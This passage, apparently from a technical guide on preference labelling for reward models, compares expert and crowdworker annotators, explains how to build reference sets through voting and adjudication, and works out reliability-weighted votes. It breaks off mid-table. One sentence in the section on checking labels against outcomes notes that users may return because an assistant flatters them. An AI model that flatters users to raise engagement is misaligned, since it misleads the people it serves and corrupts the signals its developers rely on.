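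Part of that contrast comes from the design, because the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Three models could differ on the physicians' questions and not on the laypeople's. The more useful result is that laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete.

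Experts and crowdworkers also give different reasons for their preferences. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare paragraph-length answers. They collected 260 judgments, and agreement among the experts (Fleiss' kappa) ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. They then read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 that crowdworkers had written for an earlier project. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and crowdworkers in 20. Experts based their choice on completeness 12 times and crowdworkers 6 times, while crowdworkers relied more often on conciseness or specific detail.

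These counts probably exaggerate the gap. The two groups judged different questions, and the crowdworkers, who did not have to explain their judgments, wrote about a third as much as the experts. People who write less will mention fewer considerations even if they had the same ones in mind.

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, tested indirectly for differences between experts and lay users. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared 25 pairs of answers in their own field, as did ten lay users per field. GPT-4 also judged the pairs.

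| Agreement | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with the model judge | 64% | 60% |
| Lay users with the model judge | 80% | 80% |
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |

The lay users' judgments were closer to the model's, and the specialists' explanations suggest why. The specialists objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to answers that suggested a diagnosis from vague symptoms, and the model often missed these problems. The model also tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists worried that the detail would overwhelm a patient.

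With 25 comparisons, a gap of 16 or 20 percentage points amounts to four or five pairs. The figures also don't show how often specialists and lay users agreed with each other. If each group had given one verdict per pair, 64 and 80 per cent agreement with the judge on the dietetics pairs could mean that the groups agreed with each other on anywhere from 44 to 84 per cent of them. A pilot should therefore compare the groups directly rather than through a model.

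### Generous ratings

In translation and empathic conversation, crowdworkers tend to be more lenient than experts. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites an earlier project covering 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did, and corrected very little when they had the chance.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same ten sets of translations, some by people and some by machines. Both groups used the same scale from 0 to 6, which separated the effect of the rater from the effect of the instructions. For English to German, the crowdworkers' averages ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16. The professionals rated every human translation above every machine translation, both for English to German and for Chinese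 to English, but the crowdworkers ranked one of the two human translations from Chinese to English seventh out of ten.

Three professionals rated each segment and only one crowdworker did, which gave the professionals an advantage. But averaging across well over a thousand segments should remove most of the resulting noise, and noise would not explain why the crowdworkers' scores were higher.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) covers 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts, a pool of crowdworkers and several language models answered the same 21 questions, spread across four rating schemes, about the helper's replies. The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers, and 0.60 between experts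 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

One of the four sets contained practice conversations about trouble at work. In 48 per cent of the conversations where the experts judged the helper dismissive, at least one crowdworker judged the same helper validating or understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. In one conversation the helper wrote "we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated a personal difficulty as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed with the experts, while the other three took it as validation, encouragement to say more, and a sign of understanding, respectively.

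The 48 per cent is a share of conversations, not of crowdworkers. Each conversation had between two and eleven crowdworkers, with a median of three, and one careless crowdworker was enough for the conversation to be included in the 48 per cent. The three experts were also authors of the paper, and one had trained with another, which may have made them agree more than unconnected experts would.

The experts' labels aren't obviously the better ones. For nine of the questions, the people who had described their problem also rated the reply they received. The crowdworkers agreed with these ratings more than the experts did on six of the nine, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may both rate generously, which would make their ratings look alike. But if the target preference is whether the recipient feels understood,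 a developer has no good reason to replace the crowdworkers' labels with the experts'. The experts are the better choice if the target is whether a reply follows professional standards for supportive listening.

### Opposite preferences in fiction

Experts and crowdworkers sometimes prefer different texts in creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked people from leading American MFA writing programmes and three AI models to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 blind choices between a human passage and an AI one. In one condition, the models were prompted with sample passages. In another, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

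The table converts the published odds ratios into the share of choices that went to the AI passage, and it gives Fleiss' kappa within each group.

| Question and type of AI text | MFA-trained readers chose AI | General readers chose AI | Kappa, MFA-trained | Kappa, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better written, prompted | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Closer to the author's style, prompted | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
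| Better written, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Closer to the author's style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The groups leaned in opposite directions on the quality of prompted text. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 means they agreed on individual pairs barely more often than chance would predict, but 57 per cent of 2,850 judgments is still a clear preference. An analyst who took the low kappa as proof of random clicking would have missed that preference, just as one who looked only at the high kappa in the medication example would have missed the shared error.

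The more strongly a detection program identified a passage as AI-written, the less likely MFA-trained readers were to choose it. Clichés in the passages accounted for part of this effect. General readers did not mark such passages down. The MFA-trained readers may be better at judging prose, but they had also written the human passages. Although they never judged their own, they may have favoured the kind of prose that their programmes teach. Neither group made the kind of factual error that someone makes by approving daily methotrexate. A developer building a tool for literary editors would want the MFA-trained readers' labels, while one building a tool for casual readers would probably want the general readers' labels.

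### Where experts add cost and little else

After Chakrabarty's team fine-tuned the model, both groups preferred the AI passages. A developer who only needed to know which source readers preferred would have got the same answer from either group. Pay differed greatly, with MFA-trained readers earning $75 for ten judgments of quality and general readers earning about $15 an hour.

Crowdworkers may also be able to judge readability. When explaining their choices in Xu's study, experts and crowdworkers cited ease of understanding equally often, and more often than any other deciding factor. The two groups might still disagree about which answers are easy to understand, but this result gives little reason to pay experts to judge readability.

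Crowdworkers can also be good enough for ranking even when their scores are too high. In Freitag's English-to-German data, the crowdworkers and professionals agreed on the best two and worst two sets of translations, and their rankings correlated at about 0.94. For Chinese to English, the correlation was only about 0.3, so a developer can't assume that a result for one language pair will hold for another.

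Kumar's data contain a similar exception. The crowdworkers' kappa with the experts was 0.70 on whether a reply expressed warmth or concern, while kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. The comparison slightly favors the crowdworkers because it uses the experts' median rating, which is more stable than any one expert's. Even so, hiring experts for that question would have added little.

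Experts also respond to presentation. In *MedArena* (2026), clinicians compared model answers to their own medical questions and recorded 1,571 preferences. To explain their choices, they cited depth and detail, and clarity of presentation, more often than factual accuracy. The study had no lay group for comparison, but if both answers are medically sound, a clinician may choose between them based on qualities that a careful lay reader can also judge.

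### Knowledge, or instructions, pay and time?

A gap between expert and crowdworker labels may have causes other than the experts' knowledge. Experts are usually recruited differently, earn more and spend longer on each item. People with no special training might give the same labels under those conditions.

Some evidence suggests that experts and crowdworkers judge differently. *LongEval* (2023) tested whether people could detect errors that researchers had inserted into summaries. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with a "Master's" qualification were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing, and their agreement with each other (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.15. Upwork freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The freelancers' background was in writing, so careful reading probably explains more of the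 difference than knowledge of the subject.

Wu and Aji's study is also good evidence that hurried annotators miss errors, but weak evidence that only experts can find them. One answer in which they planted major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress, along with a mixture of flute-playing and yoga called "Floga". An annotator wouldn't need expert knowledge to find that advice suspicious. The experts took about two minutes per comparison, while the crowdworkers were only required to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

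Differences in instructions explain some gaps but not all. The official crowd scores for Chinese to English translation correlated negatively with a detailed error count by professionals. But those crowdworkers had compared each translation with a reference translation, not the Chinese original. When Freitag's team gave other crowdworkers the original and the professionals' scale, the correlation with the professionals' ranking was weak but positive. Everyone in Kumar's study also answered the same questions, and the gap remained on most of them.

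Pay also doesn't fully explain the difference. Xu's experts received $3.25 for a judgment that took 15 to 30 minutes, or $6.50 to $13 an hour. That is at most slightly more than the $12 an hour that Szymanski's lay users received, and the experts still wrote detailed criticisms of factual errors. In one of Kumar's four sets, the crowdworkers had up to an hour of training with feedback. They matched the experts on warmth, but on whether the reply explored the other person's feelings, their kappa with the experts was 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84 between experts.

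Careless raters who click at random pull the group's preference towards 50 per cent, but cannot push it past 50 to the other side. The general readers in Chakrabarty's study did lean to the other side, even though they had to justify every choice and the researchers excluded people who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison. Skimming is harder to rule out, because a reader in a hurry may consistently choose the longer or smoother text.

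A developer can separate these causes by adding two small groups of crowdworkers to the pilot. The first group gets the same hourly pay and as much time as the pharmacists. The second works on the usual terms but sees the correct dosing schedule beside the two answers. If better pay and more time close the gap, the developer needs careful generalists, who are easier to find than pharmacists. If seeing the schedule closes it, a pharmacist can write the correct schedule once for each prompt, and crowdworkers can check any number of answers against it. If neither change closes the gap, the groups may be applying different standards, and more money or information will not make their labels interchangeable.

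## Building a reference set when experts disagree

A pilot can show that pharmacists and crowdworkers judge medication answers differently, but not which group is right. To find out, the developer needs a reference set, a collection of comparisons whose labels it trusts enough to check other labels against. The developer can use it to estimate how often each annotator is right and to test whether a reward model has learned the crowdworkers' mistakes. Labels this reliable cost too much to collect for all the training data, so the developer collects them for a small part of it.

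The cheapest way to build the set is to ask a single good pharmacist. Suppose this pharmacist is right on 95 per cent of pairs. A second pharmacist who is equally good, and whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, will match the first on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of pairs. The developer would then think the second pharmacist was wrong almost twice as often as is really the case. More generally, if an annotator is right with probability $a$, the reference label is right with probability $r$, and their errors are independent, the annotator's measured accuracy is

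$$m = ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

With $r$ at 0.95, a perfect annotator scores 95 per cent, and one who is right 70 per cent of the time scores 68. Errors in the reference labels therefore narrow the measured gap between good and mediocre annotators. Errors that annotators share with the reference do more harm. If the pharmacist remembers an outdated maximum dose, annotators with the same belief will look reliable, and those who have read the new guidance will look careless.

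Medical researchers have worked on this problem for longest, because anyone building software to read scans needs labels for images on which specialists disagree.

### Voting and discussion

A developer with several experts can take a majority vote or use adjudication, in which the experts discuss a disagreement or a senior judge settles it. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared voting with discussion on photographs of the retina. Doctors use such photographs to grade diabetic eye disease on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative.

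Three retinal specialists graded 1,813 usable photographs separately, then discussed each one they disagreed on until they reached a consensus. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs. In the table, the specialists' consensus counts as the correct grade.

| Graders | Moderate or worse cases detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single ophthalmologists | 75–76% | 0.9–2.5% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% | 1.9% |
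| Single retinal specialists | 74–82% | 0.7–0.9% |
| Majority of three retinal specialists | 88% | 0.6% |

Voting helped both groups, but the specialists' majority still missed 25 of the 210 cases, and it had graded 22 of those as having no disease. Across all five grades, discussion changed the majority's verdict on 113 photographs and raised the severity on 97 of them. One would expect this when the hard part is noticing something small. If one specialist spots a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and the other two overlook it, they outvote the specialist who was right. The three-to-one vote on methotrexate fails in the same way.

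Some of the disagreements arose because specialists applied different rules. When judging swelling at the centre of the retina, some flagged fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre, although the protocol set the limit at one. Counting votes would have produced a label without revealing this difference. The specialists found it through discussion and regraded the affected images.

The percentages in the table measure agreement with a panel's consensus, which nobody checked against a better test of the patients' eyes. The specialists also helped to create the consensus that Krause and colleagues graded them against, which inflates their scores. If one specialist had talked the other two into a wrong grade, the other two's original grades would count as errors in the table.

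### The effect on the trained classifier

Krause's team trained a network on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades. The network predicted the screening service's grades and the ophthalmologists' grades as separate outputs, a step towards modelling each doctor separately. The team used adjudicated grades only to choose settings such as image resolution and learning rate. These grades covered another 3,737 photographs, 0.22 per cent of the size of the training set.

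They measured the result by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased eye higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the AUC rose from 0.942 with an earlier model to 0.986 with the new one. Krause and colleagues credit the small adjudicated set with much of this improvement, but the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer architecture. Sharper images alone raised the earlier model's AUC to 0.960. Nobody trained the same network with and without the adjudicated set, so how much the set itself contributed is unknown.

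There is better evidence that the reference labels changed which improvements the researchers could see. For mild or worse disease, raising the image resolution improved the AUC by only about one per cent when measured against the specialists' majority vote. Measured against their consensus, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A microaneurysm can be smaller than a pixel in a low-resolution image, and if the majority had missed it too, detecting it would not have raised a network's score. The pattern did not hold for moderate or worse disease, where higher resolution helped slightly more when measured against the majority vote. Still, a developer who compares two reward models on crowdworkers' majority labels runs the same risk, because the model that has learned to catch wrong doses may score no better than the other, or even worse.

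### Whether a second panel would agree

A panel can reach consensus because the evidence is clear or because one member is persuasive. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, tried to distinguish these causes by using two panels that had no contact with each other. Three radiologists from each panel read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings. When readers on a panel disagreed, they exchanged anonymous written comments for up to two rounds. The table shows agreement between the panels as Krippendorff's alpha. In the "any reader" column, a panel reports a finding if at least one of its three members saw it.

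| Finding | One reader each | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority voting beat single readers on every finding, but adding discussion clearly helped on only two. The difficulty with fractures is seeing them, and once one radiologist pointed one out, the others nearly always accepted it. Accepting a fracture whenever any reader saw one worked just as well without discussion. Readers disagreed about how much haziness counts as fluid in the lungs, and discussion brought their thresholds closer. For nodules, agreement between the panels fell slightly because one panel began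 answering "maybe" where it might have said "absent".

Each panel resolved 88 per cent of its disagreements within two rounds, so a developer who saw only one panel would have thought the process worked well throughout. But in one case of possible lung collapse, the members of each panel disagreed at first, and the two panels then reached opposite conclusions.

A wrong dose is probably like a fracture, in that once one pharmacist points it out, the others can check it. Whether a warning about side effects is prominent enough is a matter of degree, more like fluid in the lungs, so the panel will need a written threshold before its labels are very informative.

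### Pooling experts or trusting the best one

Discussion takes time, so a developer might prefer to rely on the best pharmacist alone. In 2016 Ralf Kurvers and colleagues tested when a group beats its best member, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They combined diagnoses by majority vote or by adopting the most confident doctor's answer. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, a summary of the work, groups outperformed their best doctor only when the members were about equally accurate; otherwise, it was better to rely on the best doctor.

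Simple arithmetic shows why. Say the best of three experts is right with probability $p$ and the other two with probability $q$ each, all independently. A vote overrules the best expert only when both colleagues disagree with them. This corrects a mistake with probability $(1-p)q^2$ and creates one with probability $p(1-q)^2$, so voting helps when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If the best of three pharmacists is right 95 per cent of the time, the other two must each be right more than 81 per cent of the time for a majority vote to be more accurate than the best pharmacist alone. Two colleagues at 85 per cent raise the group's accuracy to 96.5 per cent, while two at 70 per cent lower it to 89 per cent. Adding crowdworkers to a panel of pharmacists to save money can therefore make the reference labels worse.

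*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) found that the same condition applies to reading images of the lower spine. It also covers the usual situation at the start of a project, when nobody knows who the best reader is. Pooling is then the better choice, because the group is still more accurate than its average member.

It is hard to know who is best. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues found that people whose decisions resemble other people's tend to be more accurate, both in cancer diagnosis and in geopolitical forecasting. This relationship holds only if the average person is right more than half the time. Pharmacists judging doses should meet that condition, but crowdworkers may not when a wrong dose looks plausible.

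Pooled judgments can be more accurate than those of a specialist working alone. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) combined doctors' independent diagnoses of written cases into ranked lists. Accuracy was 62.5 per cent for one doctor, 75.1 per cent for two and 85.6 per cent for nine, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Pooling doctors' diagnoses could improve accuracy*. Groups of non-specialists were more accurate than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own fields. Ranking diagnoses is a different task from choosing between two responses, so the size of the gain may differ for preference labels.

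### A screened crowd

Once a small reference set exists, a developer can use it to find crowdworkers good enough to extend it. *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling* (Duggan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) did this with short ultrasound clips. Crowdworkers labeled each clip as showing no B-lines (bright streaks that indicate congestion in the lung), separate B-lines, or merged B-lines.

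Six experts labelled 393 clips, and their majority verdict became the reference. The researchers used 195 of these clips to teach and screen users of a phone app, who competed for small cash prizes. Users saw the reference answer after judging each of these 195 clips. An opinion counted only if the user had matched the reference on at least 80 per cent of the last 50 such clips they had judged. Of 99,238 opinions from 426 users, 34,363 from 114 users passed. The researchers then took a majority vote of the opinions that passed.

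On the 198 remaining reference clips, the crowd matched the experts' verdict 87.9 per cent of the time. The individual experts averaged 85.0 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But each expert's own vote had helped decide the verdict. When the researchers compared each expert with only the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8 per cent, while the crowd's barely changed, at 87.4 per cent. A developer who grades pharmacists against a consensus they helped form will overrate them in the same way.

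The headline figure also depends on the mix of clips. The crowd was nearly perfect on the 70 per cent that showed no B-lines, but on clips with separate B-lines, the subtlest category, it was right half the time, compared with 63.9 per cent for the average expert. When all three categories had equal weight and the experts' own votes counted towards the reference, the experts' average was 78.2 per cent, slightly higher than the crowd's 76.1 per cent.

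The crowd was unusual because more than half of the users whose opinions counted reported medical experience. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the app. The study supports screening people by performance, regardless of job title, but it is weaker evidence that people without medical knowledge can do the work.

### Experts judging text

Experts seem to agree even less about open-ended writing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and estimated that experienced researchers agree with its labels 77 per cent of the time.

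Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote 135 short proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They also recorded their confidence, discussed their differences in pairs, and then revised their answers. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two in the other pair, so partners who persuaded each other could not inflate the result.

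Researchers agreed on 53 per cent of comparisons before discussion, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, and on 49 per cent afterwards. Agreement rose only among judgments made with strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent. Averaging the partners' original scores gave 57 per cent, so discussion may have added something that averaging could not. But the 68 per cent is based on only about 60 comparisons, and the researchers could revise their confidence along with their scores, so discussion may have helped partly by showing them which of their judgments deserved less confidence.

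Agreement rose from 68 to 77 per cent mostly because the team kept pairs that were easier to judge. A researcher had to be strongly confident about both proposals and score them at least two points apart. People would agree less often on ordinary pairs. Each label is still one researcher's preference, and a single researcher supplied about 40 per cent of them. The team then dropped some pairs so that a few proposals would not dominate, and other ways of choosing which to drop gave agreement from 70 to 82 per cent.

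A language model sorted 129 of the recorded disagreements by their main cause. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent, one did not know about earlier work. Discussion can correct both problems. In 23 per cent, however, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In one case, a researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step while another thought it unoriginal, and both kept their rankings after hearing the other's reasons.

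A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time per proposal would add to an already heavy workload. The schedule implies about 90 hours of researchers' time for 92 usable pairs, whereas the six ultrasound experts needed about ten hours in all for 393 clips.

### Checking labels against outcomes

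Later events can often confirm or refute a diagnosis. In *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues used mammograms and spine images that diagnosticians had rated twice. Follow-up research had established the true diagnoses, so the team could distinguish inconsistent experts from those who were consistently wrong.

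Outcomes are imperfect references too. Onega and colleagues point out that judging mammogram readers by outcomes treats every missed cancer and every false alarm as avoidable. Judging them by experts' decisions assumes that experts share a threshold for calling a patient back, but Onega and colleagues found little evidence that they do.

Preferences often cannot be checked against an outcome. If a patient prefers the warmer of two replies, no later event can show that the preference was wrong. Developers can use substitutes, such as whether users return, but users may return because the assistant flatters them. *TastyBench* tests judgment about research by predicting how quickly papers gain citations, but citations depend on fashion as well as merit.

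A reference set should therefore keep its criteria separate. Pharmacists can check whether a reply gives the right methotrexate schedule against the medicine's official information, and discussion helps them find errors. When judging tone, panel members can only report what they like, and discussion may pull them towards the taste of whoever argues best. The money would be better spent on more independent votes from people who resemble the users.

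### Assembling the set

The developer starts by sampling pairs at random from the prompts and responses it plans to train on, because picking only pairs on which annotators disagree would leave out the errors they share. If wrong doses are rare, a random sample will contain too few of them, so the developer can add more, as the chest X-ray researchers did with abnormal scans. It then has to reweight the results to match the training data when calculating overall accuracy. Suppose half the reference pairs contain a hidden dose error but only 5 per cent of the training pairs do, and a crowdworker is right on 10 per cent of the pairs with an error and 90 per cent of the others. Raw accuracy on the reference set is 50 per cent, but the figure for the training data is 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 90 = 86 per cent. The developer should also keep the separate figures of 10 and 90 per cent, because the overall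 figure doesn't show that the crowdworker misses most dose errors.

At least three experts then label each pair without seeing one another's answers, and write down their reasons. The developer permanently saves these first labels. They show how much the experts disagreed before anyone influenced them, and let the developer grade each expert against the others.

The panel should then discuss its disagreements, preferably in writing and without names, so that seniority counts for less. The discussion should bring out evidence. In one of the chest X-rays, two of three radiologists thought the heart was a normal size until the third measured it against the width of the chest. A pharmacist could similarly quote the official dosing instructions. The developer should also send the panel some pairs on which everyone agreed, because a panel that discusses only disagreements, as Krause's specialists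 did, would not catch a mistake that all its members made. When the panel settles on a rule, someone should write it down for later annotators, much as physicians wrote rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark.

Some disagreements will remain after discussion. Two medical fellows who graded eye images in *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity* (2025) reached excellent agreement on severity after eight consensus meetings, but their agreement on how much of the retina lacked blood flow remained moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If experts still split three to two on which of two sound explanations is better, the developer should record a 60 per cent probability that an expert prefers the majority's choice, rather than force a winner. Five votes give only a rough estimate of that probability, so important pairs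 should get more votes.

Those probabilities also change what counts as a good score. If 80 of 100 pairs have settled labels and the other 20 have a 60–40 split, someone who always picks the favoured response can expect to match a randomly chosen expert on 80 + 12 = 92 pairs. That is the highest expected score, so an annotator who scores 88 is close to it. On factual questions, however, a split means that the panel does not yet know the answer, and the developer should look it up or leave the pair out.

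Finally, the developer mixes reference pairs into ordinary work so that annotators can't tell which pairs are checks. Pairs used to train annotators or tune a reward model can't provide an independent final test, so the developer needs a separate set for each purpose. The ultrasound team, for example, kept its 198 test clips apart from its teaching clips and never revealed the test answers.

### Size and upkeep

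Suppose an annotator matches 80 of 100 reference labels. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent interval around a measured accuracy $\hat a$ on $n$ items is

$$\hat a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}}$$

Here the square root is 0.04, so the interval runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. With 400 items it narrows to 76 to 84, because halving the width takes four times as many items. Breaking the results down by subject quickly widens the interval. If only 25 of the 100 pairs concern doses and the annotator gets 20 of them right, the interval is roughly 64 to 96 per cent, so the annotator could be mediocre or excellent.

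Comparing two annotators on the same pairs is more efficient, but 100 pairs may still be too few. Suppose one annotator scores 85, the other scores 80, and exactly one of them is right on 15 pairs. The first is then right on ten of those pairs and the second on five. Two equally good annotators would produce a split at least that uneven about 30 per cent of the time.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent and the reference labels are correct. A hundred pairs built from 20 prompts give the developer less information than a hundred pairs built from a hundred prompts, and the *TASTE* pairs, which reuse 50 proposals, have the same weakness. If the reference labels are right 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a measured accuracy of 80 per cent corresponds to a true accuracy of about 83 per cent, and adding items does not remove that gap.

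A reference set also goes out of date. Medical guidance changes, annotators pass answers to one another, and newer models make subtler mistakes than the ones in the old pairs. The developer can replace some pairs with new ones from the current model, and have experts relabel a few old pairs, without telling them they are repeats, to check whether their standards have changed. Each label needs a date and the version of the instructions behind it, because the instructions may change. In Krause's two adjudicated sets, for example, the specialists labelled the tuning photographs under the two-disc-diameter rule for retinal swelling and the validation photographs under the one-disc-diameter rule, so the same eye could count as diseased in one set and healthy in the other.

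## Estimating each annotator's reliability and weighting the votes

A developer can use a reference set to measure each annotator's accuracy. Suppose a pharmacist picks the better of two medication answers 90 per cent of the time and each crowdworker 65 per cent of the time. If three crowdworkers disagree with the pharmacist about a new pair, the developer needs a rule that uses those accuracies to decide between the two answers.

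### Weights when reliability is known

This calculation assumes that each answer is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes, and that annotators make mistakes independently. If the pharmacist picks answer A, the odds that A is better are 0.90 to 0.10, or 9 to 1. A crowdworker's vote for B gives odds of 0.65 to 0.35, or 1.86 to 1, in favour of B. Because the mistakes are independent, the developer can multiply the odds for votes on one side and divide by the odds for votes on the other. If the pharmacist votes for A and three crowdworkers vote for B, the odds for A are 9/1.86³, or about 1.4 to 1, so the probability that the pharmacist is right is 58 per cent.

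Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an annotator with reliability $p$ gets the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The developer adds up the weights on each side and picks the side with the larger total. The pharmacist's weight is 2.20 and each crowdworker's is 0.62. If three crowdworkers disagree with the pharmacist, their total is 1.86 and the pharmacist's choice stands. A fourth raises their total to 2.48, which is enough to outvote the pharmacist, though the probability that they are right is only 57 per cent.

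With the pharmacist against three crowdworkers, the totals differ by 2.20 − 1.86 = 0.34. If the developer trains the reward model on the 58 per cent probability, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the pharmacist's answer scores higher than the crowdworkers' answer by the same amount, 0.34. Training on the raw three-to-one vote would put the crowdworkers' answer 1.1 ahead.

Weighting matters a great deal when reliabilities differ this much. Five such crowdworkers voting by majority are right 76.5 per cent of the time, and it takes 17 of them to match the pharmacist. Adding the pharmacist to the five and counting all six votes equally, with a coin toss for ties, raises this to 83 per cent, which is still worse than the pharmacist alone. Log-odds weights raise it to 90.7 per cent. The crowdworkers then overrule the pharmacist only when all five vote the other way, and they add less than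 one percentage point to the pharmacist's accuracy.

An annotator who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right 10 per cent of the time has a weight of −2.20, so their reversed votes are as informative as the pharmacist's.

### When crowdworkers make the same mistakes

Now suppose that each crowdworker is still right 65 per cent of the time overall, but they are all wrong on the same 20 per cent of comparisons. On the rest, they are right just over 81 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Their majority vote cannot be right more than 80 per cent of the time, however many crowdworkers vote.

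| Crowdworkers voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared error on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| 17 | 90.1% | 79.9% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 80.0% |

With five voters the two columns are almost the same, so a developer who measured only the accuracy of a small majority would miss the shared error. Comparing crowdworkers' labels with each other is a better check, because agreement well above what independent errors would produce is a sign that annotators are making the same mistakes. Two people who are each right 65 per cent of the time agree on about 55 per cent of comparisons if their errors are independent, and on 76 per cent with the shared error.

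Log-odds weights make the problem worse, even when the developer knows everyone's accuracy exactly. When all five crowdworkers disagree with the pharmacist, the formula gives a 71 per cent probability that the crowdworkers are right. But in this example the pharmacist is right in 86 per cent of such cases, provided the pharmacist's mistakes are spread evenly over the comparisons. Applying the formula to every comparison gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for following the pharmacist alone.

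A safer rule counts the crowd's majority as one voter and estimates its accuracy from the reference set. A majority that is right 76 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.16, and one at the limit of 80 per cent gets 1.39. Both weights are too low to outvote the pharmacist, so the crowdworkers' labels are mainly useful for comparisons that no pharmacist has seen.

### Estimating reliability from the votes alone

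A project may have hundreds of annotators, many of whom have labelled few reference comparisons or none. Their ordinary votes still contain some information about reliability, because accurate people tend to agree with one another. If two annotators with reliabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ make independent errors, and they agree on a share $a_{ij}$ of comparisons, then

$$2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$$

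Three annotators give three such equations, enough to find their three reliabilities. In the example, the pharmacist agrees with each of two crowdworkers 62 per cent of the time, and the crowdworkers agree with each other 54.5 per cent of the time. Solving the equations gives reliabilities of 90 per cent for the pharmacist and 65 per cent for each crowdworker, without any known answers. The equations also have a second solution of 10, 35 and 35 per cent, which the developer has to rule out by assuming that annotators are mostly right.

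The standard method for larger groups comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) estimates how often observers made errors in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. It describes each annotator by a confusion matrix, a table of how often the annotator gives each label for each true answer.

A confusion matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure. Suppose a crowdworker who likes long answers picks the longer one 90 per cent of the time when it is better, but picks the shorter one only 40 per cent of the time when that is better. If the two cases are equally common, their accuracy is 65 per cent. But a vote for the longer answer gives odds of only 0.90 to 0.60 in its favour, a weight of 0.41, while a vote for the shorter one gives odds of 0.40 to 0.10, a weight of 1.39. The matrix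 is less useful if the labels are "left" and "right" and the interface shuffles the sides.

The table below shows how the method works. Annotators 1 and 2 are pharmacists and annotators 3 to 5 are crowdworkers, but the algorithm receives only the votes. L is a vote for the longer answer and S is a vote for the shorter one.

| Comparison | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share for L |
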